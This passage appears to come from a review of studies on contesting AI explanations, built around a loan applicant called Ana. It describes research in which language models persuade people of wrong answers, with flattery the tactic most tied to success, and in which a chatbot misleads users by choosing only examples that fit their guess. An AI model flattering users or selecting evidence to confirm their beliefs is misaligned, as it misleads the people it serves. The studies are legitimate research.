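U is the model's uncertainty, and S is the strength of the user's argument, as scored by a language model. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the model counts an applicant's grades as −10 points and the user thinks they deserve +5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the new weight is −2.5, halfway between the two. Even a very weak argument, with S at 0.1 and U unchanged, moves the weight to about −8.3.

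This is closer to compromising than to resolving a disagreement by argument, because the system never has to identify which of its claims was wrong. Nineteen participants said the updates made them feel listened to and respected, but 13 didn't know why or how the system had changed its assessment.

Two smaller studies found no clear benefit from conversation. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict bike rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model. Half could question an assistant built on a language model, and the other half were given written questions and answers. In a later test without this help, the two groups predicted about equally well and spotted 34% and 31% of the model's weak points, respectively. A study this small could miss a modest benefit. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating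 Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard that offered the same explanations of heart disease predictions. The five participants saw advantages in both, and the three who were interviewed wanted a combination.

### How often do people object?

In the discussion study, participants expressed doubts or questions in 32% of conversations and accepted the chatbot's arguments in 17%. But the chatbot pointed out disagreements and invited people to respond, so the 32% doesn't measure how often people challenge explanations unprompted. He and colleagues required chatbot users to view at least two explanations per case, so their study can't show how many would have asked for one. Kruschel and colleagues let participants choose and found that they made only modest use of either kind of help, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus.

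This evidence doesn't show how often a bank's customers would ask "why?" without a prompt. Madumal and colleagues' transcripts don't show it either, because the chatbots in them were weak.

There is better evidence of what people say when they do object. Ma, Zheng and colleagues sorted 226 statements from a pilot with 30 people. About a third drew on personal experience or belief, such as the view that a statement of purpose matters most because it is in the applicant's own words. Another 18% compared a value with others, for example by pointing out that one applicant's grades were not much lower than the last one's. In a fifth of the statements, people said how much a fact should count, or disputed the weight the model gave it, without offering evidence. Many of these statements are counterarguments, which Walton and Krabbe's permissive dialogue does not allow but rules for ordinary users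 need to.

### When a good defence supports a wrong answer

When Ana challenges the refusal, a language model may defend it convincingly even if it is wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this danger in live chat. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much participants trusted the model by then.

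| | Model with a record of right answers | Model with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded people who learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Persuaded people who got no such feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, there was no statistically reliable difference in how persuasive the two models were (bottom row). People did not learn from talking to the model that it had been wrong every time. Live conversation was considerably more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

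Lenders get little feedback of this kind on refusals. If the bank turns Ana down, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid the loan, so a loan officer could hear convincing arguments for mistaken refusals for years without learning to distrust them.

AI models can argue well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment the humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further. These issues had no correct answer, so the result doesn't show how often people end up believing something false.

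Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A dialogue rule could similarly limit the system to one short argument per turn. Ana would then have time to examine each premise, though she would still face an opponent as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The experiment did not test whether shorter replies help people reject wrong answers.

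### When agreement supports a wrong answer

An agreeable system carries the opposite risk. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how such a system can mislead a perfectly rational person without making a false statement, just by choosing examples that fit what the person already thinks.

Their user starts with some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability. The user tells the system one hypothesis, h*, receives a new example, d₁, and updates by Bayes' rule:

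p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

If the examples come from the real process, a user who sees enough of them will reach the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses considered. If the system instead draws them from what h* predicts, and the user doesn't realise this, they grow more confident in h* whether or not it is true.

Suppose a user is looking for the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks "going up in twos" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Suppose also that the true rule is "any even numbers" and that one in ten even-number sequences goes up in twos. The user suggests "going up in twos", and the system gives 8-10-12 as an example. The user's probability for the wrong rule rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, and a second example of the same kind raises it to 0.99. A random sequence of even numbers would have ruled out "going up in twos" nine times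 in ten.

Other users would start by suggesting the right rule, and the system's examples would make them more confident in it. Batista and Griffiths prove that these effects cancel out. The probability of the wrong rule in this example, averaged over all users, stays at exactly 0.5, so users become more certain without getting closer to the truth as a group.

The study tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1, now an older model. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, then two more sequences from the chatbot. Each time, they guessed the rule behind the sequences and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

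| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Contradicting guesses did not help significantly more than confirming them, so simply opposing the user is not an obvious remedy. People shown random examples did far better than those who used the default chatbot. However, the puzzle was abstract with nothing at stake, and more people in the random group left before giving a final rating.

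Requiring a system to name a ground for any retraction would not prevent this, because every example can be true and the system need not retract anything. Suppose Ana believes her short time in the job caused the refusal and asks to see similar cases. The system could list five other applicants with new jobs whom the bank refused, and she would become more sure of a false explanation. A random sample of recent decisions on people in new jobs might include the colleague who got a loan after the same 8 months. The bank should therefore choose examples independently of the user's theory.

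### Better outcomes or more acceptance?

Giving people a way to object may make them more content with a system without improving its decisions. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants were more willing to accept even a deliberately inaccurate system if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. A bank could exploit this by offering a chat window for objections that never change its decisions.

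Discussion instead lowered participants' trust in the system in the study by Ma, Zheng and colleagues, perhaps because it exposed the model's weaknesses. Participants also followed less of the system's bad advice. Trust and satisfaction are therefore poor measures of whether a chance to object helps users.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in false claims but built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. If the same is true of loan decisions, an officer who spots one bad recommendation with the system's help may still miss the next one when working alone.

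None of these experiments gave people a decision about themselves and a real chance to overturn it. They therefore cannot show how many wrong refusals applicants could get corrected if they had a right to contest them, such as the one in European law, or whether that right would only make applicants feel more fairly treated.

### Evidence on both sides, without a recommendation

If people defer too readily to a system that defends one answer, the system could instead set out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Tim Miller, one of Madumal's co-authors, proposed this in 2023 as "evaluative AI" (described by Vasileiou and colleagues).

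The steering chatbot in the loan study applied part of this idea by comparing the user's reasons with the model's, but it did not improve decisions. Participants still saw the model's prediction, so the study did not test the full proposal.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested another part of it in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people.

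| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But they were no more accurate overall than people who saw the model's full reasoning, because they also rejected more right answers. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Participants also read fixed text and couldn't question either side.

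Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how the first model reached its answers. People's sense that they understand what caused an output is therefore not evidence that the explanation describes the actual cause.

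Balanced evidence would suit a loan officer who has not yet decided on Ana's application. If the system showed both Ana's short time in her job and her savings, the officer would have to weigh them. The evidence for leaving out the system's recommendation is limited but encouraging. Ma, Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people thought more analytically when an AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation.

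Once the bank has refused Ana, the same approach would let it avoid its burden of proof. She would get a list of points on each side, but she needs the bank's reason for thinking that her 8 months in the job outweigh her savings.

### Nobody has tested the dialogue rules

None of these experiments enforced rules of commitment and retraction. Both Jones and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the AI a side to argue, so it was not required to withdraw claims it could not support. The chatbot in the admissions study did change its position, but it followed a formula that never required it to give a reason. Five participants complained that it didn't remember earlier discussions, a problem that a commitment store is meant to prevent.

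Mirsky and colleagues recommend dialogue protocols that specify permitted moves and commitments. Vasileiou and colleagues call for tests of whether people can find and correct a system's mistakes in less time than they would need to work alone. The added time could be considerable, since time per decision increased seven-fold in the admissions study.

A direct test would compare three groups of people who receive the same advice, some of it wrong. One group would get a fixed explanation, one an unrestricted chat, and one a chat where software enforces the dialogue rules. Researchers would have to count both the wrong advice that people rejected and the right advice that people or the system abandoned.

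It would also need to vary whether the stated reason was the real one. These experiments mainly measured whether people could tell good advice from bad, which concerns the output claim. An applicant might get a wrong refusal reversed and still believe a false explanation of what caused the refusal, and none of the studies would have counted that as a failure.
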